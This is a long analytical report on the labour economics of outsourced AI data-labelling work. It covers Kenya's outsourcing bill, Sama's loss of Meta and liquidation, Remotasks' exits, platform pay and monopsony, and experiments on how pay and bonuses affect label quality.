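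The value of that protection to a client depends on whether the vendor can pay the workers if they win. Suppose a client spends $10 million a year on data work in Kenya, and workers have a 5 percent chance each year of winning $4 million, for an average cost of $200,000 a year. If only the vendor is liable and it can afford to pay, it has to add about $200,000 a year to its price to cover the risk, so the client saves nothing.

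Now suppose the vendor has only $1 million. It can't lose more than that, so it adds just $50,000 to its price, and the buyer saves $150,000 a year. When the workers win, they receive $1 million instead of $4 million. Averaged over many years, they lose the same $150,000 a year that the buyer saves.

In this example the buyer saves only 1.5 percent of the contract, which is unlikely to outweigh a large wage difference between countries. The benefit could still matter to a company such as Meta, which might worry more about a precedent that workers elsewhere could use than about the compensation.

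The bill may do little for freelancers on platforms. Its definition of an employee starts with people employed for wages or a salary, so a platform that treats its workers as self-employed could argue that the definition doesn't cover them. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, wants Clause 10 to classify people hired online as employees, according to Kipruto. Alutalala has worked for Uber for 11 years and says the company makes no health or pension contributions for him.

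### The workers' petition and the 2026 debate

The Kenya Union of Gig Workers opposed the bill within weeks of its publication, but the Senate passed it on August 7, 2025. The following month, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025) reported that 36 digital workers had challenged it in the High Court, arguing that the Senate had not consulted the public properly.

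The trade union federation COTU sided with the workers. Its leader, Francis Atwoli, said the bill "weakens the protection of workers' rights", according to Citizen Digital's *COTU raises concern over proposed Business Laws Bill*. COTU asked the Senate to recall the bill and change the clauses it believed would shield multinational companies.

The High Court dismissed the workers' petition in June 2026. Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled that the petition was premature because the bill was still before parliament and not yet a law that anyone could challenge. The ruling didn't settle whether the clause was constitutional.

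The National Assembly began its main debate on June 30. According to the transcript, Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* (2026), Ichung'wah traced the bill's contents to the Finance Bill of 2024, a tax bill that failed. He said the government had divided its proposals among four bills and the public had already had two chances to comment. Ojiambo Oundo, an opposition-party member who supported the bill overall, doubted that the trade committee had ever held consultations on it.

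Members of Parliament spent most of the debate on other parts of the bill, including counterfeit medicines and brokers who cheat foreign investors. Kuria Kimani, who chairs the finance committee, wanted remote employees to have the same rights as people in offices. Opponents of one clause saw it as a shield for foreign companies, but no speaker discussed that concern or asked whether a worker could still sue the client.

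Ichung'wah adjourned the debate the same day because a committee was still considering parts of the bill. On July 8, Kipruto reported that the bill remained at second reading and that debate would resume after the Assembly returned on July 28. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's signature.

The bill may also have to go back to the Senate, because Kimani said his committee would propose an amendment and the two houses must agree on a final text. This can take months. The Assembly returned a meteorology bill to the Senate with amendments in August 2025, and that bill became law only in March 2026 (National Assembly of Kenya, 2026).

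### Tax concessions and labor concessions

The Senate bill containing the outsourcing clause would also set up a single office where investors could handle registration, tax, permits and access to economic zones. Holders of an investment certificate would be entitled to six work permits for shareholders and partners and six for managers and technical staff. Kenya's other inducements in 2026 included a zone law, relief from value-added tax (VAT) for labor outsourcing, and a Cabinet policy on outsourcing.

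These measures have different costs for workers:

| Inducement | What the investor gains | Possible cost to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Single office for investors | Less time and paperwork | Little, if labor inspectors remain independent |
| Work permits | Easier hiring of foreign managers and technicians | Fewer senior jobs for Kenyans |
| Zone tax breaks and VAT relief | Lower taxes or a lower price for outsourced labor | None directly, but less revenue for public services |
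| Making the vendor alone answer for claims | Less legal risk for the client | Less compensation if the vendor can't pay |

VAT relief can make outsourced labor cheaper for a client that can't reclaim the tax, but like other tax concessions, it doesn't change employment law. The outsourcing clause is different because any benefit to the client comes partly from limiting what workers can recover.

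The single office is harder to classify. The investment promotion authority would run it, and the office's services would include "labour compliance obligations". As in Kenya's export processing zones, an agency whose job is to attract investors would be closely involved in how those investors meet labor rules. But the bill leaves each agency's legal powers intact, so labor officials stationed in the office could still enforce the law.

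Tax concessions can also fail to bring jobs. Kimani told the Assembly that some land registered as special economic zones was empty, while companies there claimed large tax deductions. His proposed amendment would make investors report how many people they had hired and what technology they had passed on to Kenyans. Reporting its workforce every year would make it harder for a vendor to claim incentives for jobs that didn't exist, but a headcount wouldn't show how the vendor treated its workers.

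The countries Kimani took as models were Singapore, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates, while Ruto had mentioned India and the Philippines. Kimani's three are better known for fast administration than for cheap office labor. Kenya could copy their investor services without adopting any other country's labor laws.

### Sama loses Meta

Sama, formerly Samasource, presented itself as a company that helped poor people into better work. It claimed that its workers' incomes had quadrupled after four years, and that it wanted people to move on to other jobs within two. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) asks whether that happened. The IFC is the World Bank's arm for private business. The title suggests that a vendor can pass a physical safety inspection while its workers' jobs depend on a client who may leave.

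On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract that Sama had tried to keep. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that the contract had supported a significant part of Sama's operations there, and that most of the affected employees worked on it.

Capital FM gives no reason for Meta's decision. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, said only that changes in client programs were normal in the industry. Possible reasons include lower demand for the work, a cheaper supplier, dissatisfaction with Sama and fear of Kenyan courts.

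Kenyan law entitled the employees Sama made redundant to compensation, but it couldn't make Meta, Sama's client, continue the contract. Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act requires notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each full year of service, so someone who had worked at Sama for three years was entitled to 45 days' pay on top of notice. Sama had to pay the severance itself, just after losing much of its income.

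On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was closing down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. The letter blamed lawsuits.

### Whether the lawsuits drove the work away

Sama's collapse supports Ruto's warning only weakly because of its timing. Workers sued, a court allowed them to pursue Meta, Meta left and Sama failed. But Meta remained a major customer until April 2026, about four years after TIME's investigation and 19 months after the appeal ruling. If the threat of Kenyan lawsuits had been enough to drive Meta out, it had reason to leave much sooner.

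Meta might have been waiting for a contract to expire or for the bill to pass, and large buyers need time to train workers elsewhere. Litigation could therefore have contributed to a late departure, but the order of events is weak evidence that it did.

The letter to creditors is better evidence that lawsuits hurt Sama than that they drove Meta away, because Sama's managers knew its finances better than anyone outside the company. Legal fees can use up a small company's money, and bad publicity can put off new customers. But the managers also had a reason to emphasize the lawsuits, since creditors might otherwise ask why the company had relied so heavily on one client.

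Like Sama, other data-work vendors depend heavily on single clients, according to the SOMO study. This dependence leaves them fragile even if nobody sues them.

Lawsuits and dependence on a client can also combine to make a vendor unprofitable when neither would alone. A hypothetical vendor with $20 million in annual revenue, $13 million in staff costs that rise and fall with the amount of work, and $5 million in fixed costs such as rent makes a profit of $2 million. Legal costs of $1 million would cut that profit to $1 million. Losing a client worth a fifth of its revenue would instead reduce revenue to $16 million and staff costs to $10.4 million, leaving a profit of $600,000. With both the legal costs and the lost client, the vendor would lose $400,000 a year.

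In this example, the managers could truthfully tell creditors that the company would have survived without the lawsuits, but it would also have survived if the client had stayed. Something similar may have happened to Sama, though the size of each effect is unknown without its accounts.

Evidence from other firms would help show which explanation is right. If buyers with no connection to the moderators' cases had also left Kenya after the September 2024 ruling, fear of liability would be a more plausible explanation. If they had stayed and Meta had hired another Nairobi vendor, the problem would more likely have been Sama. A general fall in demand for routine labeling would also appear in other countries, including those where workers have little chance of suing a buyer.

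The outsourcing clause would probably not have helped Sama. Sama would still have been responsible for its workers' claims, so the clause could have helped only by giving Meta a reason to stay. No public evidence shows that Meta's decision depended on it.

It is also unclear where the work went. Sama described the program as discontinued, so some of the work may have ended instead of moving to another country. Capital FM doesn't name a replacement vendor. The 1,108 lost jobs therefore can't be counted as jobs lost to a country with weaker protections.

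More is known about Meta's content moderation, which moved earlier. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that about 150 people in Accra, Ghana, were moderating Meta's content for another vendor, Majorel. Workers described depression, anxiety and insomnia, and lawyers were preparing claims on their behalf. Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, disputed the allegations.

Meta's move to Accra is the best evidence here that work can leave a country after workers go to court. It doesn't show that Ghana relaxed its laws to get the work, or that legal risk was Meta's only reason for the move. If Meta's aim was to avoid lawsuits, the move gained it a few years at most, because similar work in Accra soon led to similar complaints.

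On November 17, 2026, eight days after the news of Sama's liquidation, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described continuing disagreement over who was accountable for the harm to content moderators in Kenya. A worker with a claim against only Sama, the vendor, must now compete with its other creditors for whatever remains. The moderators can still pursue Meta because the courts allowed them to sue the client as well. If the law confined claims to the vendor, future workers in their position might have no solvent company to sue.

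## How platforms move tasks between countries, and what workers are paid

When Sama lost Meta's work, Kenyan law required it to give its Nairobi staff notice and severance pay. Two years earlier, in March 2024, the labeling platform Remotasks had left Kenya by closing workers' accounts. Its owner, Scale AI, treated the workers as independent contractors, and redundancy rules protect only employees. A platform can also enter a country, or cut its pay there, without any government changing a law.

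### How a platform opens and closes a country

A BPO firm that enters a new country has to find office space, managers and staff, while a platform mainly needs people to sign up. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the sign-up process at Outlier, another Scale AI platform. Workers enter their name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, upload identity and tax documents, and set up payment, usually through PayPal. They can start taking tasks once the system has verified their account.

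The platform can set a different rate for each country. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier pays the customary local rate, so contractors in poorer countries earn far less than those in Europe or the United States. The platform can send more tasks to lower-paid countries, and it can stop offering tasks or block accounts in countries where it no longer wants workers.

Earnings can fall even if rates stay the same. Suppose 1,000 Filipinos share 8,000 hours of tasks a day at $2 an hour, so each earns $16 a day. If the platform recruits 1,000 people in India and divides the work equally, each Filipino gets four hours and earns $8. A worker who still spends eight hours at her computer, working or waiting for tasks, now makes $1 an hour.

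For tasks that need no particular language, the share of work that would move (*m* in the two-country game) could be close to 1. But governments have little to offer a platform whose workers are self-employed, because the minimum wage never covered them. Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that rates how platforms treat workers, sees a race to the bottom between platforms rather than countries, in which each platform is under pressure not to improve conditions unless its rivals do.

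### Remotasks in Venezuela, the Philippines and Kenya

Around 2018, Venezuela's currency became nearly worthless and educated Venezuelans looked for work that paid in dollars. Remotasks created a program to attract them. Venezuelans made up as much as 75 percent of the workforce at companies such as Scale AI and Mighty AI that year, according to Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*. The workers and researchers it interviewed say generative AI has since made such jobs scarce and badly paid.

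Former employees estimated that 10,000 or more people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks. Tan and Cabato (2023), in *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, interviewed 36 current and former freelancers there. At first they could earn as much as $200 a week. The minimum wage was $6 to $10 a day depending on the region, or at most $60 for a six-day week. In 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, its rates fell sharply. A former staff member said pay on some projects went from $10 a task to less than one cent. The owner of an outsourcing firm blamed Remotasks for auctioning work globally, which he called "vicious competition".

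Competition from lower-wage countries can't explain all of that fall. Even if Indians and Venezuelans had been willing to work for a tenth of what Filipinos earned, a $10 task would still have paid $1. The tasks must have changed too, perhaps because the company split long jobs into tiny ones. The timing also fits the competition explanation less well than it seems to, because Venezuelans were already a large part of Scale AI's workforce three years earlier. Rates for the same task before and after Remotasks opened in India would be much better evidence, but probably only Scale AI has them.

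The Philippine government did not cut protections to keep the work. Officials told Tan and Cabato that they weren't sure how to regulate the platform, and the head of the information technology department called data annotation an "informal sector" with no protective rules. If competition between countries lowered Filipinos' pay, it was because a company looked for cheaper workers.

Kenya's government was promoting Remotasks shortly before the platform left the country. In January 2024 President Ruto met a student, Brian Kipchumba, who earned money on the platform, and in February he told the student's story at a summit in Dubai, according to TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless*. In early March, Remotasks ended its Kenyan operations without giving workers a specific reason. The technology journalist Jon Gold, citing Rest of World, reports that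 Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month.

The company's email promised to pay Kenyans for the work they had completed. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes a user who had lost access to an account with $45 in it. Other workers' trouble had begun in December, when AirTM, the service that paid them, started investigating money they had earned through Remotasks. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports that AirTM then froze their accounts and returned the money to Remotasks, on the grounds that people had obtained it improperly. One worker could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend.

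Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker who campaigns on behalf of the others, found his interviewees by contacting people the closure had affected. Their accounts don't show how many people lost money, or whether some of them had broken the platform's rules. Fraud is one possible reason the platform left Kenya. A change in labor law is an unlikely reason, because Kenya hadn't made any changes that applied to the platform's workers.

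Some Kenyans found other ways into the market. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posted an advertisement on Facebook as "Tudor", a Romanian who would let someone use his Outlier account in return for most of its earnings. Six Kenyans wanted the work and said they could get around Outlier's location checks with residential proxies, which make a person appear to be connecting from a home in another country. Other Kenyans label data for Chinese companies. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes Ken, who sits at his laptop in Nairobi at 3 a.m. and watches short videos several times to decide whether they are in slow motion. When an American platform cuts its rates, Kenyans could work for Chinese companies instead, if they can find the better-paid tasks.

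### The same work at different prices

The trade in accounts exists because Outlier's rates depend on a worker's apparent location. A man in India offered the reporters his account for $25, but few people want Indian accounts because the pay is so low. Victor, one of the Kenyans, said he did mathematics and chemistry tasks through a Canadian's account and kept half the earnings. If Canadian accounts paid $30 an hour and Kenyan ones $3, he would make $15 an hour, five times the Kenyan rate, and the Canadian would make the same without doing any of the tasks.

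If Outlier accepts Victor's answers at the Canadian rate, skill can't explain the whole gap between the two rates. However, workers keep their borrowed accounts only if their answers pass, so Victor may be more skilled than the average applicant. He could also be exaggerating. AlgorithmWatch couldn't check much of what people in these groups told its reporters, and one seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates fraudulent accounts, and one of the six Kenyans said it had blocked 40 of his.

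Sometimes a client needs workers from a particular place. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings of Latin American Spanish. A company that wants to sell a voice assistant in Madrid has a reason to pay for local accents, but that reason doesn't apply to tasks such as solving equations.

Platforms could reasonably defend some difference in pay between countries, because living costs differ and a single world rate would remove much of their reason to hire in poor countries. But if a company sets its rates by local custom, workers in low-wage countries will earn little even when their work is worth as much as anyone else's.

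### Why low pay doesn't drive workers away

Economists call an employer's power to hold wages down monopsony. They measure it with the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage by which an employer's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. In a highly competitive market the elasticity is very large, because an employer who pays slightly less than the others soon loses all its workers.

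*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated the elasticity of labor supply on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in two ways. It used machine learning on a large set of posted tasks to separate the effect of pay from other differences between tasks, and it reanalyzed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1. In Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018), Suresh Naidu, one of the economists, described an earlier estimate that raising pay by 10 percent attracted only 1.4 percent more workers. In a competitive market, he said, the same raise might double or triple the number of workers.

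Suppose that 1,000 people each produce one label for 10 cents, and the elasticity is 0.1. If the buyer offers 11 cents, 10 more people accept. The buyer pays them $1.10 in total and also pays the original 1,000 an extra cent each, which adds $10. The 10 extra labels therefore cost $11.10, or $1.11 each, so the buyer gains from raising its offer only if an extra label is worth more than that. If the elasticity were 10, the same offer would attract another 1,000 people, and each extra label would cost 12 cents.

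An employer facing an elasticity of *ε* makes the most profit by paying *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of what one more worker's output is worth. At an elasticity of 0.1, that is 9 cents per dollar of value. Across labor markets generally, employers could pay about 88 cents per dollar, according to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines many earlier studies.

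Theory predicts the 9-cent rate for a buyer who uses all of this power, and many may not. Some need their labels quickly or want to avoid a bad reputation on workers' forums. The estimates also vary. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) estimated that half of the Mechanical Turk workers studied would work for $1.38 an hour or less, and that the elasticity at that wage was 0.43, which would make the profitable rate 30 cents on the dollar. Many clients on Mechanical Turk also set their own prices, so the figures apply only loosely to a platform that sets the rates itself.

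Naidu gave several reasons for the low elasticity. About a tenth of the clients posted 98 to 99 percent of the tasks, workers could not sort tasks by actual hourly pay, and some workers preferred certain tasks. Workers could only accept or refuse the offered price.

With this much power, a platform can cut pay without moving any work. Recruiting in a country where workers have even fewer alternatives can help it cut pay further. The estimates also weaken the argument that stricter rules would price workers out of their jobs, because a buyer who pays 10 cents for something worth a dollar could pay 20 and still gain. But one country's minimum rate might not raise pay if the platform can get the same labels from a country without one.

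### What Fairwork's scores measure

Fairwork gives each platform up to two points on each of five subjects: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform must earn the first point on a subject before it can earn the second. The 2023 scores below come from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the project is based.

| Platform | Score in 2023 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | 5 |
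| Appen | 3 | 3 |
| Remotasks | 1 | 2 |
| Clickworker | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 |
| Microworkers | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that Fairwork found no adequate evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that a platform fails every test. Appen showed that it had a minimum-wage policy but couldn't get the point for it because it hadn't earned the first pay point. Remotasks earned no points for pay, but it earned both points for conditions after it began paying for the time workers spend loading and reviewing tasks and limited how many tasks one person could claim.

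Fairwork scores can also rise faster than working conditions improve. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, raised its score from 1 to 8 largely by rewriting its terms, and Fairwork cautions that someone still has to check whether workers benefit. National labor law has the same gap between rules and practice.

Office-based data work doesn't necessarily score much better. In a separate assessment, Fairwork (2025) gave Appen's center in Imus, in the Philippine province of Cavite, 4 out of 10. That assessment used different criteria, so the extra point doesn't mean Appen's office workers are better off than its freelancers.

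### Unpaid hours and missing payments

For its 2025 ratings, Fairwork surveyed 776 platform workers in 100 countries. About 31 percent had at some point not been paid for work, and 38 percent had been paid late. Platforms were the main source of income for 58 percent, but only 35 percent felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time.

These percentages do not describe data workers as a whole. Fairwork included translators and designers, and sampled up to 70 people from each global platform, regardless of the platform's size. It left out anyone with less than a month's experience, including people who quit at once because they weren't paid. For a few platforms, it recruited through social media groups or workers' forums, where people with complaints may be more common. The survey is better evidence that payment problems are widespread than of their exact rate on labeling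 sites.

In the Philippines, 34 of Tan and Cabato's 36 interviewees said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for completed tasks. Scale AI called such problems "exceedingly rare", but supervisors regularly posted notices of late or missing payments on the platform's internal messaging system. Journalists may hear mostly from workers with complaints, so the interviews can't show what share of the 10,000 workers lost money. The notices don't depend on who was interviewed, which makes them stronger evidence against Scale AI's claim. More recently, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quoted an Outlier worker who said they got "nothing at all". Outlier didn't answer specific questions about alleged wage theft.

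Even when a platform pays in full, it may pay for only part of a worker's time. Fairwork (2022) found that workers spent more than 8.5 hours a week on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking qualification tests. In its 2023 survey, unpaid tasks took up 26.8 percent of working time, according to Outsource Accelerator. At that share, $3 per paid hour comes to about $2.20 per hour worked.

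Records of actual work avoid some of the problems with surveys. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) tracked 2,676 people who did 3.8 million tasks. Median pay was about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. The exact figures depend on how researchers count time spent searching for tasks or doing work that the client rejects. The average client paid over $11 an hour, but clients who paid less posted much more work. If one client offers 10 hours at $12 and another offers 990 hours at $2, a platform could truthfully advertise that its average client pays $7 an hour, even though the average hour of work pays $2.10.

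Prices per task are even less informative. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* mentions labeling that paid as little as $1.77 a task, which could be very good or very bad pay depending on whether the task takes one minute or two hours.

Alejandra, a Peruvian who labeled data for Appen, told Fairwork that she had to both wait for tasks and compete for them. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours, but on some days made $1 to $3. She received alerts when tasks were available, but other people had taken them by the time she opened her computer. She sometimes worked until midnight or later.

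### Contracts and sudden dismissals

Alejandra's work ended in September 2024, the day after she earned $30, the most the platform allowed her in a day. She woke to find her account on a client's site deactivated. An automated reply listed possible offenses, including poor work and logging in from abroad, but she says she committed none of them. Four months later she still had no explanation. Forty percent of the workers Fairwork surveyed didn't know they could appeal decisions like this.

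Vendors' employees at least have fixed-term contracts, though the terms can be short. In Kenya, CloudFactory now offers contracts of three and six months on new projects. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents this as progress, which suggests that workers had even less security before. The Data Labelers Association, which had about 1,100 members in June 2026, has few ways to pressure companies that can leave. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the association's president, Joan Kinyua, points to "name and shame" campaigns and cross-border worker networks.

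### Distressing material

Some data workers spend whole days looking at disturbing images. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, told AFP that labelers have to zoom in on the wounds of dead people to outline them for an AI system, and that nobody provided mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia, its secretary general, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job writing sexual messages to strangers while posing as various people. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and the work damaged his marriage, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026).

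Kanyugi, Asia and Kinyua, three of the Kenyans most often quoted on this work, are all officers of the same association. Their testimony is firsthand and detailed, but people may become organizers because their experiences were bad.

Equidem, a labor rights group, spoke to more people, but not to a random sample. Du and Okolo cite its 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression. One worker can report several incidents, so fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports 113 interviews and includes a fourth country, the Philippines, so the 76 may be only some of the participants.

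Equidem also combined content moderators with data labelers. Watching violent videos all day is very different from drawing boxes around cars, so a combined figure doesn't show how much risk labelers face. Some people may also have stayed out of the study because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Equidem's interviews are good evidence that the work can cause serious harm, but they don't show how often.

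### Women in Latin America

Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela in 2025 and found that many women chose the work because they were also caring for relatives. Mushro describes María, a mother of two in Caracas, who logs in to Remotasks at 4 a.m. If she is 15 minutes late, other people may have taken all the tasks. If she gets one, a bad review can leave her unpaid after hours of work. In between, she looks after her child and her elderly mother.

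Half of Mushro's respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4 percent had two or more jobs. No whole number of people out of 30 gives 71.4 percent, so some respondents probably skipped questions. Mushro, who works for the labeling company Sapien AI, found participants partly by asking annotators to pass the survey on, which tends to reach people who know one another.

The small survey fits a pattern in wider research on wages. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* finds that employers have more power to set wages for women, who may find it harder to search for other jobs or care more about things like location. A woman who can't leave her mother alone may keep labeling at a rate that would make someone else quit. Even so, several women in Mushro's survey said they had not experienced discrimination. Women can still earn less on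 a platform that offers everyone the same rate if they have less time to wait for good tasks.

### Whether the work pays more than the alternatives

The common defense of data work, that it pays better than anything else the workers could get, has some merit. An older Oxford Internet Institute study of online gig work in six countries, including Kenya and the Philippines, found higher pay and more autonomy alongside the risks. Abdi, a Kenyan whom Fairwork interviewed, started on Remotasks as a student, supports himself through online work and calls the experience rewarding. In the early days of Remotasks, some Filipinos earned $200 a week, which was very good pay by local standards.

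In 2026, WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association compared Kenyan workers' pay with the minimum wage and with a living wage, a harder standard to meet because it covers a worker's basic expenses. Their version of the living wage, called the Living Tariff, includes costs that self-employed people have to pay themselves, such as insurance, internet access and electricity.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
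| Average earnings in the previous month | 21,850 shillings (about $170) | 26,107 shillings (about $200) |
| Earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs | 94% | 72% |
| Earned at least the Living Tariff | None | About 20% |

Men earned more in total than women but were less likely to reach the minimum wage. This is possible because the minimum-wage comparison adjusts for hours, and some men worked very long hours. One reported 229 paid hours in a month. The women averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. If those hours are counted, a woman with 180 paid hours would earn 10 percent less per hour than if only her paid hours were counted.

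Only 57 people completed the survey, with similar numbers of men and women, so one woman's answer could change the women's percentages by three or four points. The survey was voluntary and took place during the layoffs at Sama. Workers worried about their jobs may have been more likely to respond, and nine in ten said they were concerned about their future. The monthly earnings cover only each person's main platform or employer, so they leave out income from any second job.

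If the Kenyan figures are roughly right, most of the workers earned more than the legal minimum wage, which didn't cover them, but not enough to live on. That is low pay for people who mostly had bachelor's degrees. Pay at other vendors looks similar. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) finds that data workers at outsourcing firms barely earn more than the minimum wage, especially after counting unpaid labor.

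Freelancers in the Philippines did worse, and those Tan and Cabato interviewed said they often earned far below the minimum wage. In Peru, Alejandra would have made between $220 and $330 a month if she had reached her daily target on 22 days. Her laser eye surgery cost $300, which Fairwork describes as almost a basic monthly salary there, so even a good month would have brought in only about a basic salary. She also had no sick pay, and she could not work for two months after the surgery.

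A job can pay better than local alternatives and still pay much less than the work is worth to the buyer. The monopsony estimates suggest that this is common on task platforms, because workers with poor alternatives have little reason to turn down a low offer. The advantage over other jobs may not last. Remotasks attracted Filipinos with good pay, then cut its rates after some had come to depend on the platform. Philip Alchie Elemento, a former Remotasks worker, told Tan and Cabato that Scale AI could exploit Filipinos "because they know we don't have a choice".

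## How pay, time pressure and distress affect the labels

Platforms can often cut pay without losing many workers, because people with few alternatives tend to accept what they can get. Low pay harms AI training only if those workers' labels get worse. Most experiments on this question used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers can randomly assign people different pay for the same short task.

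### Whether higher pay buys better work

In a 2009 experiment, Mason and Watts found that people who earned more per task did more tasks but did not do them better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes this as anchoring, in which workers base their idea of a fair wage on the pay offered.

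Other researchers got similar results. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* lists two more studies in which financial incentives did not improve accuracy. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* reports that pay affected workers' satisfaction and whether they dropped out, but not their performance. Clients on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they dislike, so even an unhappy worker has a reason to do a good job.

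Pay may still affect data quality. Some of the early experiments compared rates so close together that workers may not have cared about the difference, and many paid far less than any minimum wage. *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) instead set rates around the Indian minimum wage, and found that Indian workers gave better data when they earned more. Their data was worse than Americans' even at the highest rates, which may partly reflect differences in language. This result is more relevant than most because India is a major host of data work, but the task was filling in surveys.

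Indian workers don't necessarily respond to money more than other people do. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* reanalyzed an experiment in which people pressed two keys as many times as they could in ten minutes. Money motivated them more than psychological encouragement, such as telling them how well others had done, and the difference was larger among Americans than among Indians. Pressing keys takes effort but no judgment, so this result may not apply to labeling.

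Some workers say they rush when the pay is bad. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* quotes one who said that people given an underpaid task "will probably rush through". Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study in which lower-paid workers were more likely to reduce their effort. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention.

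### Bonuses for accuracy

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) best explain these conflicting results in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 American workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found, and this group found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. Workers promised the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each instead of an average of 97 cents. Each additional typo found therefore cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

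A bonus of five cents had little or no effect. Ho and colleagues also tried the one-dollar bonus on three other tasks:

| Task | Was extra time linked to better work? | Did the accuracy bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Reading handwriting | No | Very little, since accuracy was already about 95% |
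| Transcribing accented speech | No | No, although accuracy was only about 75% |

They concluded that bonuses help when trying harder produces better work. Most people could already read the handwriting, and trying harder didn't seem to help them understand the difficult accents.

Workers' beliefs about rejection matter too. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the 50 cents to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. Their explanation is that a worker weighs the chance of payment against the effort. If *q* is the quality of the work, *p* the basic pay, *b* the bonus and *c*(*q*) the cost of the effort, the worker chooses *q* to maximize:

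*p* × Pr(basic pay | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

For example, suppose a careful job costs a worker 25 cents' worth of effort and a quick one costs 10 cents. She thinks the client will always accept careful work and will accept quick work 90 percent of the time. She expects careful work to win a bonus 80 percent of the time and quick work 20 percent of the time. Her expected gain, in cents, is then:

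| Offer | Quick work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 35 | 25 |
| $2 | 170 | 175 |
| 50 cents plus a 5-cent bonus | 36 | 29 |
| 50 cents plus a 50-cent bonus | 45 | 65 |

The worker rushes when her basic pay is 50 cents, and a 5-cent bonus doesn't change that. Either a 50-cent bonus or basic pay of $2 makes careful work worthwhile. But raising her basic pay would give her no reason to be more careful if she knew that the client accepted everything. In this model, higher pay improves the work only if careless workers risk losing that pay.

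Arbitrary rejection also removes the incentive to work carefully. Suppose a client accepts only two tasks in ten, as one Indian freelancer described, and accepts careful work no more often than quick work. At 50 cents per accepted task, the worker averages 10 cents per task submitted, so she breaks even on quick work and loses 15 cents on each careful task. A platform that wrongly withholds pay therefore treats its workers unfairly and can also get worse labels.

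Buyers can also reward workers for agreeing with one another, even when the buyers don't know the right answer. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an experiment comparing many incentive schemes, in which a penalty for disagreeing with other workers was one of the two that worked best. It raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08. When the right answer is unclear, though, such a penalty encourages workers to guess what most people will say, and a labeler who notices a subtle falsehood that others are likely to miss is better off not reporting it.

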